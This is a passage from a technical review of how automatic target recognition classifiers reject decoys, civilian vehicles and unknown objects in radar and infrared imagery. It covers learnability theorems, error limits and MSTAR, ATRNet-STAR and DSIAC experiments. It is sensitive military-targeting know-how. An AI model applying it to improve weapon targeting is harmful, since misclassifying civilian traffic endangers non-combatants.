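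The second premise is too strong for neural networks. A network uses the same weights for every image, so a training step on one decoy also changes the output for images that look nothing like it. In the echo example, a network that computed |x|, the size of the difference from an average tank, would learn from the decoys at 3 to reject the one at −3, while a network that used x itself would not. Decoys on one side give the network no reason to choose |x|, but if the developers add some on the other side, a single threshold on x no longer works and a threshold on |x| does. Varied negatives may therefore constrain a network's output even for images very different from them, because they affect which features it learns.

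*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) proves a limited version of this reply. Any rule that performs well on a broad set of outliers also performs well on a narrower set inside it. Broadening the set can therefore eliminate rules but not add any, so the worst remaining rule is no worse than before. However, the theorem compares only upper bounds on the error. Broadening the set does not raise the bound, but the bound may still be high, and the actual error need not fall. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, saw almost no gain beyond 30 kinds of outlier.

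Adding more negatives can also make the classifier miss targets. According to *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), training with auxiliary outliers gives the model a more conservative boundary around the known data. In the echo example, such a boundary rejects the tank at −2.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, are much more pessimistic. In networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, they looked for the directions in feature space that best separated each of several sets of unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Restricting a standard distance score to the best directions for each set raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But in one of the networks, the best directions for one set made detection worse on the others. This supports the first premise, because a feature that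 helps detect one kind of non-target can make other kinds harder to detect.

Li and colleagues also argue that neither outlier exposure nor an added "unseen" class solves the problem, since neither directly addresses whether an input comes from a different distribution. The experiment on directions can't establish that claim, because its networks were trained only on known classes. It doesn't show how much a broad set of negatives would have changed their features.

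Whether a network rejects inputs far from its training examples depends on which features it learned, so such rejection is not entirely accidental. Varied negatives make it more likely, but nothing in the training data guarantees it.

High-dimensional geometry can help too, even without negative training examples. In three dimensions, a quarter of all directions lie within 60 degrees of a given one, but in a hundred dimensions fewer than four in a million do. So if an unfamiliar object's features point in a random direction, they will almost never point towards "tank". Under a similar assumption, *Beyond the Simplex* proves an upper limit on false acceptances that shrinks exponentially as the number of features grows. The assumption may be tolerable for some clutter, but it is a poor one for decoys, which are designed to look like tanks and, if the design works, have features that point closer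 to "tank".

### When rejection is learnable

Fang and colleagues ask whether an algorithm trained only on n target images can learn to reject the non-targets in a mixture of both. They call the problem learnable if some algorithm comes as close as desired to the best available rule as n grows. The same algorithm must do this for every pairing of targets and non-targets under consideration, so whether the problem is learnable depends on which pairings are allowed.

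If one allows all of them, no algorithm succeeds, except in trivial cases. The main obstacle is overlap. Suppose some decoy images are identical to some tank images. If decoys make up 1% of what the sensor sees, the best rule accepts the ambiguous images, and if they make up 99%, the best rule rejects them. The training set contains only tanks and looks the same in both situations, so whichever rule the algorithm chooses will be wrong in one of them.

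Fang and colleagues proved that rejection can be unlearnable even when targets and non-targets never overlap. This happens when the rules in a family can accept infinitely many different inputs and every input is rejected by at least one of them. A finite VC dimension makes a family learnable in ordinary classification, but it is not enough here. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, and it is generally finite for neural networks of a fixed size.

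For standard fully connected networks, the non-overlapping problem is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a chip of 128 by 128 pixels with 256 grey levels can take about 10^39,457 forms. With a single target class, the family of rules must also be able to represent almost every possible division of those forms into targets and non-targets, which no real network comes close to doing.

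Fang and colleagues also found that if non-targets always differ from targets by at least a fixed distance, rejection is learnable under suitable conditions, and a simple nearest-neighbour method achieves it. They regard the case of unknowns that look similar to targets as an open question.

They also show that if the list of possible target distributions is finite and the inputs are bounded, rejection is learnable exactly when each target distribution has a single rule that is nearly the best against every non-target distribution that might accompany it. A single reject class is therefore adequate if one rule works against all the decoys and clutter that could appear, but not if two possible decoys require incompatible rules.

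*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to performance measured by AUROC. The ranking of images that best separates tanks from one decoy may not be the best for another, and images of tanks can't be used to predict which decoy will appear.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached a less pessimistic view by distinguishing two standards of success. The weaker standard requires that an algorithm eventually succeed on any permitted pairing, given enough training targets. The stronger one also requires that developers can know beforehand how many targets are enough.

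| Assumption about targets and non-targets | Succeeds eventually? | Amount of data known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | No | No |
| They are always more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the target region has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and the probability density of one of them changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the target region has a known maximum size |
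| They never overlap, and the target region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| As in the previous row, and the targets are spread continuously | Yes | No |

A "no" means that no algorithm works for every pairing that fits the assumption. It might still work for many of them.

The method for the second row accepts anything within τ of a training target. In the echo example, with τ = 1, the classifier accepts everything from −2 to 2, which just includes the tank among the trees and still excludes the decoy at −3. The method relies on the assumption that no non-target comes within τ of a target. That assumption might be reasonable for rocks, but a decoy maker is trying to make it false.

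Garov and Chaudhuri also show that a lack of overlap between targets and non-targets guarantees little on its own. If a share α of the inputs are non-targets, no learning method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every non-overlapping case. With 10% non-targets, that limit is 9%, compared with a 10% error from accepting every input. They suggest that practical methods do better because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties.

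All these learnability results assume that the developers have no non-targets to train on, and Garov and Chaudhuri explicitly exclude outlier exposure. The results therefore do not prove that a reject class fails. With examples of decoys A, B and C, rejecting those three becomes an ordinary classification problem. Whether the examples also help the classifier reject decoy D depends on how people build decoys, which no theorem can settle.

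### The limit that no training removes

Suppose the developers know everything about decoy D and the real tank, including how often each possible image of either one occurs. Even the best possible classifier will still make mistakes if some images could come from both.

Let P(x) be the probability that a real tank produces image x, and Q(x) the probability that a decoy does. If tanks and decoys are equally common, the best rule is to choose the more likely source for each image. Its errors come from the less likely source, so the smallest possible error is

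½ Σ min(P(x), Q(x)) = (1 − TV(P,Q)) / 2

where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all images. It is 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions of images and 1 when they have no image in common. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives this standard identity for software that tries to detect AI-written text, but nothing in the derivation depends on text.

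An invented sensor with three possible readings makes the calculation concrete:

| Reading | Real tank | Decoy | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Strong | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column adds up to 0.4, so TV is 0.6 and the smallest possible error is 20%. The best rule accepts only strong readings. Out of 100 tanks and 100 decoys, it misses 30 tanks and accepts 10 decoys, which makes 40 errors in 200 decisions. More training images or a larger network cannot lower that error rate.

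TV also limits how low both error rates can be at once. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) proves that the largest achievable gap between the acceptance rates for two sources equals their TV. With a TV of 0.6, a classifier that accepts 95% of real tanks must therefore accept at least 35% of decoys. With the sensor in the table, it must accept 70% of decoys, because reaching 95% means accepting every strong and medium reading and half of the weak ones.

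The 20% applies only when tanks and decoys are equally common. With nine tanks for every decoy, calling everything a tank minimises total errors for this sensor. This rule accepts every decoy but is wrong only 10% of the time, so a low overall error rate does not mean that a classifier rejects decoys.

A better decoy lowers TV by moving Q towards P. If an improved decoy gives weak, medium and strong readings with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, TV falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the smallest error rises to 35%. A poorer sensor lowers TV by merging images that a better one would distinguish. If haze or distance makes medium and strong readings indistinguishable, TV for the original decoy falls to 0.5 and the smallest error rises to 25%.

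More evidence can raise TV. Schnell points out that adding to an observation never makes the best possible classifier worse, though it may not make it better. With two independent readings of each object, the smallest error for the sensor in the table falls from 20% to 14%. The number of readings needed grows quickly as TV shrinks. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) cites a result that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples when TV is δ, or about a hundred when TV is 0.1. Successive frames from one camera are not independent, because they show much the same view of the object. Adding a thermal image to a radar image would probably help more than adding another radar image from the same angle.

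A network may also fall well short of the sensor's limit because it discards information. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped so heavily that a distance score reached an AUROC of only 0.537, barely above chance. Dogs and cats are easy to tell apart in the photographs, but the training task never required the network to separate them. Better training can fix this kind of overlap.

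Reducing an image to a single score, such as the largest logit or the length of the feature vector, may discard still more information. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, for any such score there are other distributions whose scores match those of the training data exactly. A test that uses only the score flags images from these distributions no more often than it flags the training data.

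### From the theorems to a particular decoy

The theorems give no value of TV for an inflatable T-72 seen by a particular radar. The 0.6 in the example is invented, and estimating the actual value would require images of the inflatable and a real T-72 under the same conditions. Even with those images, a test can only give a lower bound on TV. If a classifier accepts 90% of real tanks and 20% of the copies, TV is at least 0.7, subject to sampling error. If it accepts both at the same rate, the copy may be excellent or the classifier may be poor, and the acceptance rates alone don't show which.

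Such a measurement also applies only to the tanks and copies tested. Schnell makes the same point about writing, where no single distribution covers everything people write. Tanks in snow, under netting or seen from behind produce different distributions of images, and so do decoys from different workshops. A system for general use has to work even on the tank and decoy distributions that are closest to each other, and a high TV for one pair is little evidence of a high TV for the others.

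The impossibility results are no more specific. They show that for any method, some pairing of targets and non-targets defeats it, but that pairing may be a mathematical construction that nobody could physically build. Real decoys have to obey physics and fit a budget, which rules out many of the distributions that the proofs allow. Experiments on real objects are needed to measure how much easier this makes rejection.

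## Radar experiments with vehicles left out of training

Most radar experiments of this kind use the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) image collection, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA produced in the 1990s. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate that more than half of all studies of target recognition in SAR images still rely on it, and *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes it as a key benchmark after three decades. Experimenters train a classifier on some of the vehicles, leave others out, and count how often it labels a left-out vehicle as one of the known ones.

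### Ten vehicles on grass

The public set has ten vehicle types: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 troop carriers, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 lorry and the D7 bulldozer. Each chip has one vehicle at its centre, and the chips for each type show it from all sides. The resolution is 0.3 metres, so a seven-metre hull spans only about 23 resolution cells.

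In the standard test, developers train on images taken at a depression angle of 17° (how far below the horizontal the radar looks) and test on images taken at 15°. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition*, list 2,747 training images and 2,425 test images for this split, with one serial number for each type, so all 274 test images of the bulldozer show the same D7. Two degrees is a small change, and modern networks correctly identify about 99% of the test images.

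Experimenters choose which MSTAR vehicles serve as confusers. The lorry and the bulldozer are the natural candidates, but Xiao and colleagues treated both as known types and held out the T-72, the BMP-2 and the BTR-70. In the main comparison of *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) used those three vehicles as the only known types and held out the other seven. Both splits separate similar vehicles, with one of the two tanks and one of the two BTRs known and the other of each pair held out.

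### Filters and trajectories

Much of the early work used correlation filters, which are templates that the software slides across the chip. The output peaks where the template matches, and a peak above the threshold counts as a target. A tank's radar image changes as the tank turns, so each vehicle needs several filters, each covering a different range of viewing directions.

Researchers first used such filters to reject background clutter. The MSTAR bibliography on AFRL's website (2004) includes a paper on a filter, EMACH, that improves clutter rejection. Patnaik and Casasent (2005) state in *MINACE filter classification algorithms for ATR using MSTAR data* that no earlier work with this family of filters had dealt with confusers. Their filter has a setting, c, that trades tolerance of changes in the target against discrimination from other objects. They selected c automatically by trying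 the filters on a validation set that included confusers and clutter. The confusers thus influenced the filter without forming their own class, which is a weak form of training on non-targets. A later test on the same confuser types would therefore not be a held-out test.

Ramamoorthy and Casasent meanwhile used a different classifier. They described each chip by the strengths of its spatial frequencies, which stay the same when the vehicle shifts within the chip. As a vehicle turns through a full circle, these features trace a closed path in feature space. The classifier finds the path nearest to a new image and rejects the image if that path is too far away. Their most demanding test had eight target types, two confusers, and variants of the targets, which are vehicles configured differently from the training examples. Variants make rejection harder because the classifier has to accept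 a T-72 with altered equipment while rejecting a different vehicle that may lie no further from the path. Their tests used four confusers in all, two of which earlier experiments had also used. Patnaik and Casasent (2007), in *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data*, later extended their filters from a three-type problem to all ten types.

According to Xiao and colleagues, Scherreik and Rigling brought open-set recognition to MSTAR around 2016, using two versions of the support vector machine. Both versions convert the machine's score into a probability that an image belongs to a known type and reject the image if that probability is low. Scheirer and his co-workers, who had earlier proposed the second boundary as a remedy for open-space risk, developed one of the two, the Weibull-calibrated version.

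### Adversarial outlier exposure

Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, combined outlier exposure with adversarial training, in which developers train a network on images that they have altered to make it fail. In outline, each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of target images and change the pixels slightly, within a fixed limit, in whatever way most increases the classification loss.
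2. Take a batch of auxiliary images of other things and change their pixels within the same kind of limit, this time to make the network favour one target name as strongly as possible.
3. Adjust the weights so that the network names the altered targets correctly and spreads its probability evenly over the target names for the altered outliers.

In the notation used for outlier exposure, the network minimises

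average over targets of max −log σ_y(x + δ) + λ × average over outliers of max H(U; σ(x + δ))

where δ is the change to the pixels and each maximum runs over all changes within the limit.

The second step matters when an outlier looks harmless. Suppose an unfamiliar crane gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 for tank, truck and armoured personnel carrier. Its loss is 1.11, against a minimum of 1.10, so ordinary outlier exposure changes the network very little. But a slight change to the pixels might turn the probabilities into 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, which raises the loss to 2.10. Adversarial outlier exposure trains the network on the altered image until such changes no longer make it classify the crane as a tank with high confidence.

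Inkawhich and colleagues tested the method on SAMPLE, a dataset that pairs measured and simulated radar images of MSTAR vehicles. They report that it nearly doubled the detection of unfamiliar objects in key settings, compared with ordinary training. If that means the share of unfamiliar objects caught, the ordinary network caught at most slightly more than half of them in those settings. The method also did well when all the training images of targets were simulated, which a later section covers.

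The abstract describes the auxiliary images as a large, diverse and unlabelled set but does not specify whether they came from a radar. If they were radar images of other vehicles, the network would have had to learn differences between vehicles. If they were ordinary photographs, it could have relied on the difference between speckle and photographic texture, much as a digit classifier can reject a picture of a frog without learning the shape of any digit. Small changes to the pixels would not remove the difference in texture.

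SAMPLE has limits as a test. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) repeated some of the earlier work on simulated training data and concluded that SAMPLE is flawed and should be used with caution, although adversarial training still performed best. The SAMPLE and MSTAR images in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) also cover only directions from 10° to 80° around the vehicle, less than a fifth of the circle. Such a test would not reveal a decoy or classifier that fails from behind.

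Inkawhich's dissertation, *Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods* (2021), went on to let a deployed classifier collect images from its surroundings and retrain on them. A small number of collected images quickly improved its detection of unfamiliar objects. This could shorten the useful life of each new decoy design, but the system would first have to sort the images correctly. It could mistake a convincing decoy for a tank, and retraining would then reinforce the error.

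### OpenMax and its rivals

Several groups adapted OpenMax, which compares an image's whole pattern of logits with the typical pattern for each class. *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images* (Oveis, Giusti and colleagues, 2022) modified it to address its limitations and tested the new version on MSTAR without using any information about the unknown types. Other radar studies mostly use OpenMax as a baseline.

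Wang and colleagues compared it with several newer methods, all with the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 as known types and the other seven MSTAR types held out:

| Method | Known vehicles accepted | Held-out vehicles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 74.9% | 20.7% |
| EVM, which fits extreme-value curves around training images | 91.8% | 7.7% |
| O-SAR, which models the boundaries of each class | 94.4% | 3.4% |
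| ML-GAN, which uses a generative network | 99.3% | 0.9% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 99.7% | 0.4% |

The standard test set has 1,838 images of the seven held-out types, so 20.7% would be about 380 false acceptances and 0.4% about seven.

Their method uses the network's own targets to train it to reject unknown objects. In the version with six known types, each training round treats four as known and two as unknown, and the network learns to name the four and reject the two. The roles change from round to round, with 15 possible pairs of unknowns. Because a given tank can be a target in one round and an unknown in the next, the network has to learn to compare an image with the types known in that round rather than memorise a list of vehicles to reject. The method is attractive where developers have no images of decoys, though every unknown used in training is still a vehicle from the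 same collection.

The comparison fixes one threshold for each method, such as 0.20 for OpenMax and 0.0001 for O-SAR. Each row in the table therefore shows results at only one threshold, and a different threshold for OpenMax would have changed both of its percentages. The choice of threshold probably doesn't explain the whole gap between OpenMax and O-SAR, because OpenMax failed to recognize more known vehicles and also accepted more held-out ones.

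With six known types and 100 training images of each, Wang and colleagues' method accepted 0.39% of held-out vehicles in the standard test, where the radar's depression angle barely changes between training and test. It accepted 7.99% when the change in angle was larger, but only 0.88% when the test used different versions of the vehicles. The near-perfect figure in the table therefore depends on testing at nearly the same angle as in training.

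Xiao and colleagues used the opposite split, with seven known types and the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 held out. They combined reciprocal points with a first network layer based on a physical model of radar, in which a vehicle's echo is the sum of echoes from separate edges and corners. The layer starts with filters that match such echoes. They used no confusers in training. They measured accuracy over known and unknown images together, so naming a lorry correctly and rejecting a T-72 both count as successes.

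The new method reached 89.0% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for a threshold on the largest logit and 73.7% for OpenMax. Of the 2,425 test images, 1,838 show vehicle types used in training. A network that classified all of those correctly and never rejected anything would score about 76%, more than OpenMax. Bendale and Boult had warned that OpenMax would struggle with fine variants of known classes, and the T-72 is closely related to the T-62, which was used in training.

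The plain threshold came within 2.3 points of the specialised method. This fits Vaze and colleagues' finding that special methods lose much of their benefit when the ordinary classifier is good. Xiao and colleagues also found that the methods best at naming known vehicles did best with unknown ones. They ran each experiment three times but did not report the spread between runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the 2.3-point gap would remain if the experiments were repeated.

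### One field, one radar

Known and held-out vehicles in MSTAR share a sensor, a resolution and a processing chain. Liu and colleagues note that the collection covers three areas of grassland, but that most of the public images come from one of them. This makes the tests stricter in one respect, because a network cannot reject a BTR-60 for having a sharper image than the other vehicles or for standing on concrete.

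However, a network can still identify a vehicle from the grass around it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, found that a network could name the type in 73% of MSTAR images with the vehicle blanked out, a result covered in the later discussion of cues. If each known type appears on its own recognisable patch of ground, the network may reject a held-out type because its patch is unfamiliar. The low acceptance rates would then partly measure familiarity with the ground. In the field, such a network would reject a real T-72 in a meadow that was not in its training images. The accuracy tables of Wang and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues cannot distinguish this explanation from a real ability to tell vehicles apart.

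The held-out vehicles are also harder to reject than decoys in some ways and easier in others. A T-62 is harder to reject than a plywood tank because it has a steel hull, a turret and a long gun. A radar classifier that can separate it from a T-72 on the vehicle alone must use fairly fine details of the echo, and a crude copy would probably get many of those details wrong. But nobody designed the T-62 to match another tank's echo, and nobody adjusted any of MSTAR's ten vehicles after seeing what a classifier rejected. The experiments therefore cover only a few accidental look-alikes, with one physical vehicle for each type in the usual split.

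### Forty civilian vehicles

Few recent radar experiments keep confusers properly separate from the training data. Flynn and colleagues come closest to the classical design, although they rely largely on simulated training images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* defines unfamiliar data more broadly. Its test sets include two known vehicle types at a depression angle of 30°, photographs of small household-sized objects, and random noise. A classifier should accept the first set and reject the other two, but photographs and noise are very unlike a good decoy.

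Much larger collections now exist. ATRNet-STAR, which Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology spent nearly two years building, covers 40 vehicle models: 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special vehicles. The radar recorded them in five kinds of scene and at four depression angles, from 15° to 60°. According to Shaya, who worked with 97,375 images, the reported total of 194,324 counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

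ATRNet-STAR could supply the ordinary traffic that a military classifier has to reject. Its official tests vary conditions such as the scene, angle or radar band between training and test, but they do not withhold any vehicle types from training. *SAR-GTR* (2025) describes one setting that adds the ten MSTAR types. If those ten were treated as targets and the forty civilian models as confusers, a network could separate the two groups by differences in scene or resolution, which is 0.3 metres in MSTAR and 0.12 to 0.15 metres in ATRNet-STAR, rather than by differences between the vehicles.

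A change of scene alone is enough to make most networks fail. Shaya trained one on images from sandstone and bare soil, and it correctly identified the vehicle in 96.8% of new images from those scenes. In factory, urban and woodland scenes, its accuracy fell to 22.8%, and the official results for comparable networks range from 12.9% to 33.6%. These are errors in naming known vehicles, but a rejection threshold uses the same network's outputs. A threshold that removed most of the wrong names in the new scenes would have to reject most of the known vehicles.

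Another of Shaya's experiments comes close to an open-set test. It simulates a reference library in which a few vehicles lack training images from some relevant angles. For each pair of depression angles, he gave 30 vehicle types training images from both angles and the other 10 types images from only the first. The total number of images per type stayed the same. He then tested all 40 types at the second angle, and rotated the groups so that every type was once among the 10.

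| Training angle of the ten types → test angle | Accuracy on types without images at the test angle, if no type has them | Accuracy on the ten, if the other 30 have them | Accuracy on the 30 | Images of the ten that got one of the 30 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

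Adding images of other vehicles at the test angle made recognition of the ten vehicles worse. At the widest gap, the network misidentified nearly 90% of their images as one of the 30 better-documented vehicles, compared with 75% for random guessing. Shaya suggests that the network learned to associate the way vehicles look at an angle with those 30. He calls these errors confident misidentifications, but the experiment reports only the names the network chose, not their probabilities, so a rejection threshold might catch some of them.

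The same mechanism could affect a reject class. If developers have images of tanks from every angle but of bulldozers only from 15°, a network may learn that anything seen from 60° is a tank, and accept a bulldozer seen from that angle. If the tank images are the ones with missing angles, it may reject real tanks. Developers can address this by matching the angles of targets and non-targets in training, but they may not be able to if they depend on a few images of captured decoys.

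An aircraft's depression angle is normally known during flight, so Shaya proposes a simple safeguard. For each candidate type, the software measures the gap between the current angle and the nearest angle in the library, and it passes the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This helps with vehicles that the library covers poorly. A new decoy has no entry in the library, so its own gap cannot be measured. If the decoy is classified as a T-72 and the library covers the T-72 well at that angle, the software will not pass the image to an analyst.

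## Infrared and visible-light experiments with civilian look-alikes

Civilian cars, vans and lorries are probably the most common look-alikes in camera images used to find military vehicles. They are roughly the same size as military vehicles, their engines also run hot, and they use the same roads. Maksimovic, Bohdanets and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum-Cognitive Tunnelling Neural Networks for Military-Civilian Vehicle Classification and Sentiment Analysis*, point out that many military vehicles, particularly European-made lorries, have the same chassis and much the same cab as civilian models.

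A detector may not separate military vehicles from civilian ones at all. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested ready-made detectors on military footage. They merged tanks, army lorries, cars and vans into one "vehicle" class because the civilian images they trained on had no labels for military types. They noted that a human operator would then have to judge how threatening each vehicle was. Without an operator, the classifier would have to make that judgement.

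### Finding the difficult negatives

Most non-targets are easy. A network soon learns to reject tarmac, hedges and sky, but an image contains so many patches of them that their small remaining errors can add up to more than the large error on one lorry. Hard-negative training gives the lorry more influence. One version works like this:

1. Train the classifier on targets and a sample of non-targets.
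2. Run it over full images and collect the non-targets that it scores highest.
3. Add these to the training set, labelled as non-targets, and train again.

*Zero-Aliasing Correlation Filters for Object Recognition* (2014) credits this procedure to Dalal and Triggs and applies it to infrared videos of vehicles. Each template started with 20 images of its own vehicle and 80 background patches, and the false positives from full frames were then added to the negatives.

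Developers can also keep all the non-targets and weight them by difficulty, as in the focal loss. If p is the probability of "target" that the network gives to a non-target, the ordinary loss is −log(1 − p), and the focal loss multiplies it by p^γ. Suppose a lorry gets p = 0.9 and each of a thousand bushes gets 0.1. The ordinary loss is 2.3 for the lorry and 105 for the bushes together, so training mostly reduces the loss on the bushes. With γ = 2, the lorry contributes 1.9 and the bushes 1.1. *Boosting Infrared Small Target Detection via Logit-Domain Contrast and Adaptive Shape Refinement* (2026) uses a cut-off to apply an extra penalty only to background pixels that the network confidently mistakes for a target.

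Both versions depend on correct labels. *From Points to Targets* (2026) explains that when a single point marks each target in an infrared image, a strong response near the point may come from an unmarked part of the target. Traffic footage carries a similar risk. If an army lorry is mislabelled as civilian, it may well be among the highest-scoring "non-targets", and training will then put the most weight on rejecting a real target.

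### The nearest-negative loss

Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, built the choice of the hardest negative into the loss itself. Their network has an ordinary softmax output that picks a name, plus a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known type. The classifier for type i outputs a probability pᵢ that the object belongs to that type. These probabilities need not add up to 1, so they can all be low. For a training image of type y, the loss for the yes-or-no classifiers is

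L = −log p_y − min over i ≠ y of log(1 − pᵢ)

The first term raises the probability for the correct type. The second finds the wrong type with the highest probability and lowers that one.

For example, an image of a T-72 might score 0.8 on the T-72 classifier, 0.6 on the 2S3 howitzer classifier, 0.3 on the BMP-2 classifier, and 0.1 or less on the rest. The first term of the loss is −log(0.8), or 0.22. The second is −log(1 − 0.6), or 0.92, and depends only on the howitzer score. An ordinary binary loss would include every wrong type, so with five known types each classifier would see about four negatives for every positive. Safaei and colleagues used only the nearest negative to avoid the bias that this imbalance causes.

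In use, the softmax output gives a candidate class, and the yes-or-no classifier for that class is used to accept or reject it. Safaei and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9. If the softmax output labels a pickup as a BRDM-2 scout car but the BRDM-2 classifier gives it only 0.4, the system rejects it. The system would also reject a real BRDM-2 that scored 0.85 because it was far away.

The negatives in this loss are other known types, and the training includes no images of unlisted objects. Safaei and colleagues did not try it, but developers with pickup images could add them using only the second term of the loss, so that training on each image would lower the output for whichever target the pickup most resembled.

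They compared their loss with the ordinary binary one. On images from three distances combined, the nearest-negative loss raised the AUROC from 90.7% to 94.9% in visible light and from 91.6% to 92.9% in infrared. However, a threshold on the largest softmax probability, with no yes-or-no classifiers, reached 94.7% in visible light and 92.0% in infrared on the same images. Choosing the nearest negative clearly improved the yes-or-no classifiers, but a developer may not need them. In *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, Warner and Patel (2024) later used the method to separate ships from clutter in satellite images and found it better than OpenMax at identifying unknown imagery.

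### The Army's pickup and sport utility vehicle

Safaei and colleagues took their vehicle images from a collection that the US Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate recorded in 2006. Researchers call it DSIAC, after its distributor, the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center. The center describes it as visible and mid-wave infrared imagery of people, foreign military vehicles and civilian vehicles at various distances and angles. The civilian vehicles are a pickup and a sport utility vehicle. The military ones include the T-72, the BMP-2, the BTR-70 and the ZSU-23-4, which also appear in MSTAR.

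*FDCT* (2025) reports 340,200 visible and 174,600 infrared frames in the collection, but they show only ten types of vehicle, and neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) discarded two of the ten, the MT-LB (a tracked carrier) and the D-20 (a towed gun), because they always appear in the same image and one often hides part of the other.

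Vehicles in these images lose much of their detail with distance. Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, give the infrared camera's resolution as 640 × 480 pixels and its field of view as 3.4 by 2.6 degrees. At 1,000 metres, each pixel therefore covers about 9 centimetres, and a seven-metre vehicle seen from the side is about 75 pixels long. At 3,000 metres, it is 25 pixels long, and a vehicle two metres high is only 7 pixels tall. A gun barrel or the edge of a cargo bed may be thinner than a pixel at that distance.

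The US armed forces have much more data than this. *Infrared Imagery Datasets* (Knight, 2020) describes a collection at Eglin Air Force Base of vehicles, both cold and running, recorded through the day and night against various backgrounds. Much of it is classified, so the published results may not show how well military classifiers reject civilian traffic.

### Rejection at one, two and three kilometres

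Safaei and colleagues used eight of the vehicle types. They randomly chose five as known, left the other three out of training, and ran the experiment on three such splits. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Distance and camera | Nearest-negative method | Softmax threshold | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m, visible | 98.6 ± 1.3 | 96.1 ± 3.9 | 94.7 ± 3.9 |
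| 1,000 m, infrared | 96.3 ± 1.1 | 94.3 ± 0.9 | 93.9 ± 0.6 |
| 2,000 m, visible | 93.3 ± 1.7 | 89.4 ± 4.8 | 90.0 ± 4.1 |
| 2,000 m, infrared | 96.2 ± 1.7 | 94.9 ± 3.7 | 93.4 ± 4.1 |
| 3,000 m, visible | 92.0 ± 7.3 | 89.7 ± 5.8 | 91.6 ± 7.7 |
| 3,000 m, infrared | 87.5 ± 8.6 | 86.1 ± 7.1 | 87.0 ± 6.2 |

All three methods get worse with distance. The nearest-negative method's AUROC falls from 98.6% to 92.0% in visible light and from 96.3% to 87.5% in infrared. The method's lead over OpenMax shrinks to about half a percentage point at 3,000 metres, which is far less than the variation between runs. Much of that variation probably comes from which three types were unknown.

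The averages also do not show how the method treated civilian vehicles, and Safaei and colleagues do not list their splits or give separate results for these vehicles. Of the 56 ways to choose three unknown types from eight, 20 leave both the pickup and the sport utility vehicle among the known types, so the network learns them as targets. Only 6 make both unknown.

They describe their work as the first on open-set recognition for ATR, but others had tried it earlier. Scherreik and Rigling (2015), in *An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images*, sorted infrared images into wheeled vehicles, armoured personnel carriers and tanks, and held one or more of these classes out of training.

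### Tracked against wheeled

Cuellar and colleagues tested more clearly defined splits with their method, SCOUR, which leaves an existing classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the detector. The detector learns a score for each known type from the same training images. SCOUR expresses each score in standard deviations from the average for real examples of that type, then multiplies it by the classifier's probability for that type. It rejects the object if none of these products reaches a threshold.

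Suppose real BMP-2s have an average score of 0.9 on the detector's BMP-2 output, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The classifier assigns a sport utility vehicle a 90% probability of being a BMP-2, but the vehicle's detector score is only 0.6, three standard deviations below average. Multiplying 0.9 by −3 gives −2.7. A real BMP-2 with the same probability and a detector score of 1.0 is one standard deviation above average, so its product is +0.9.

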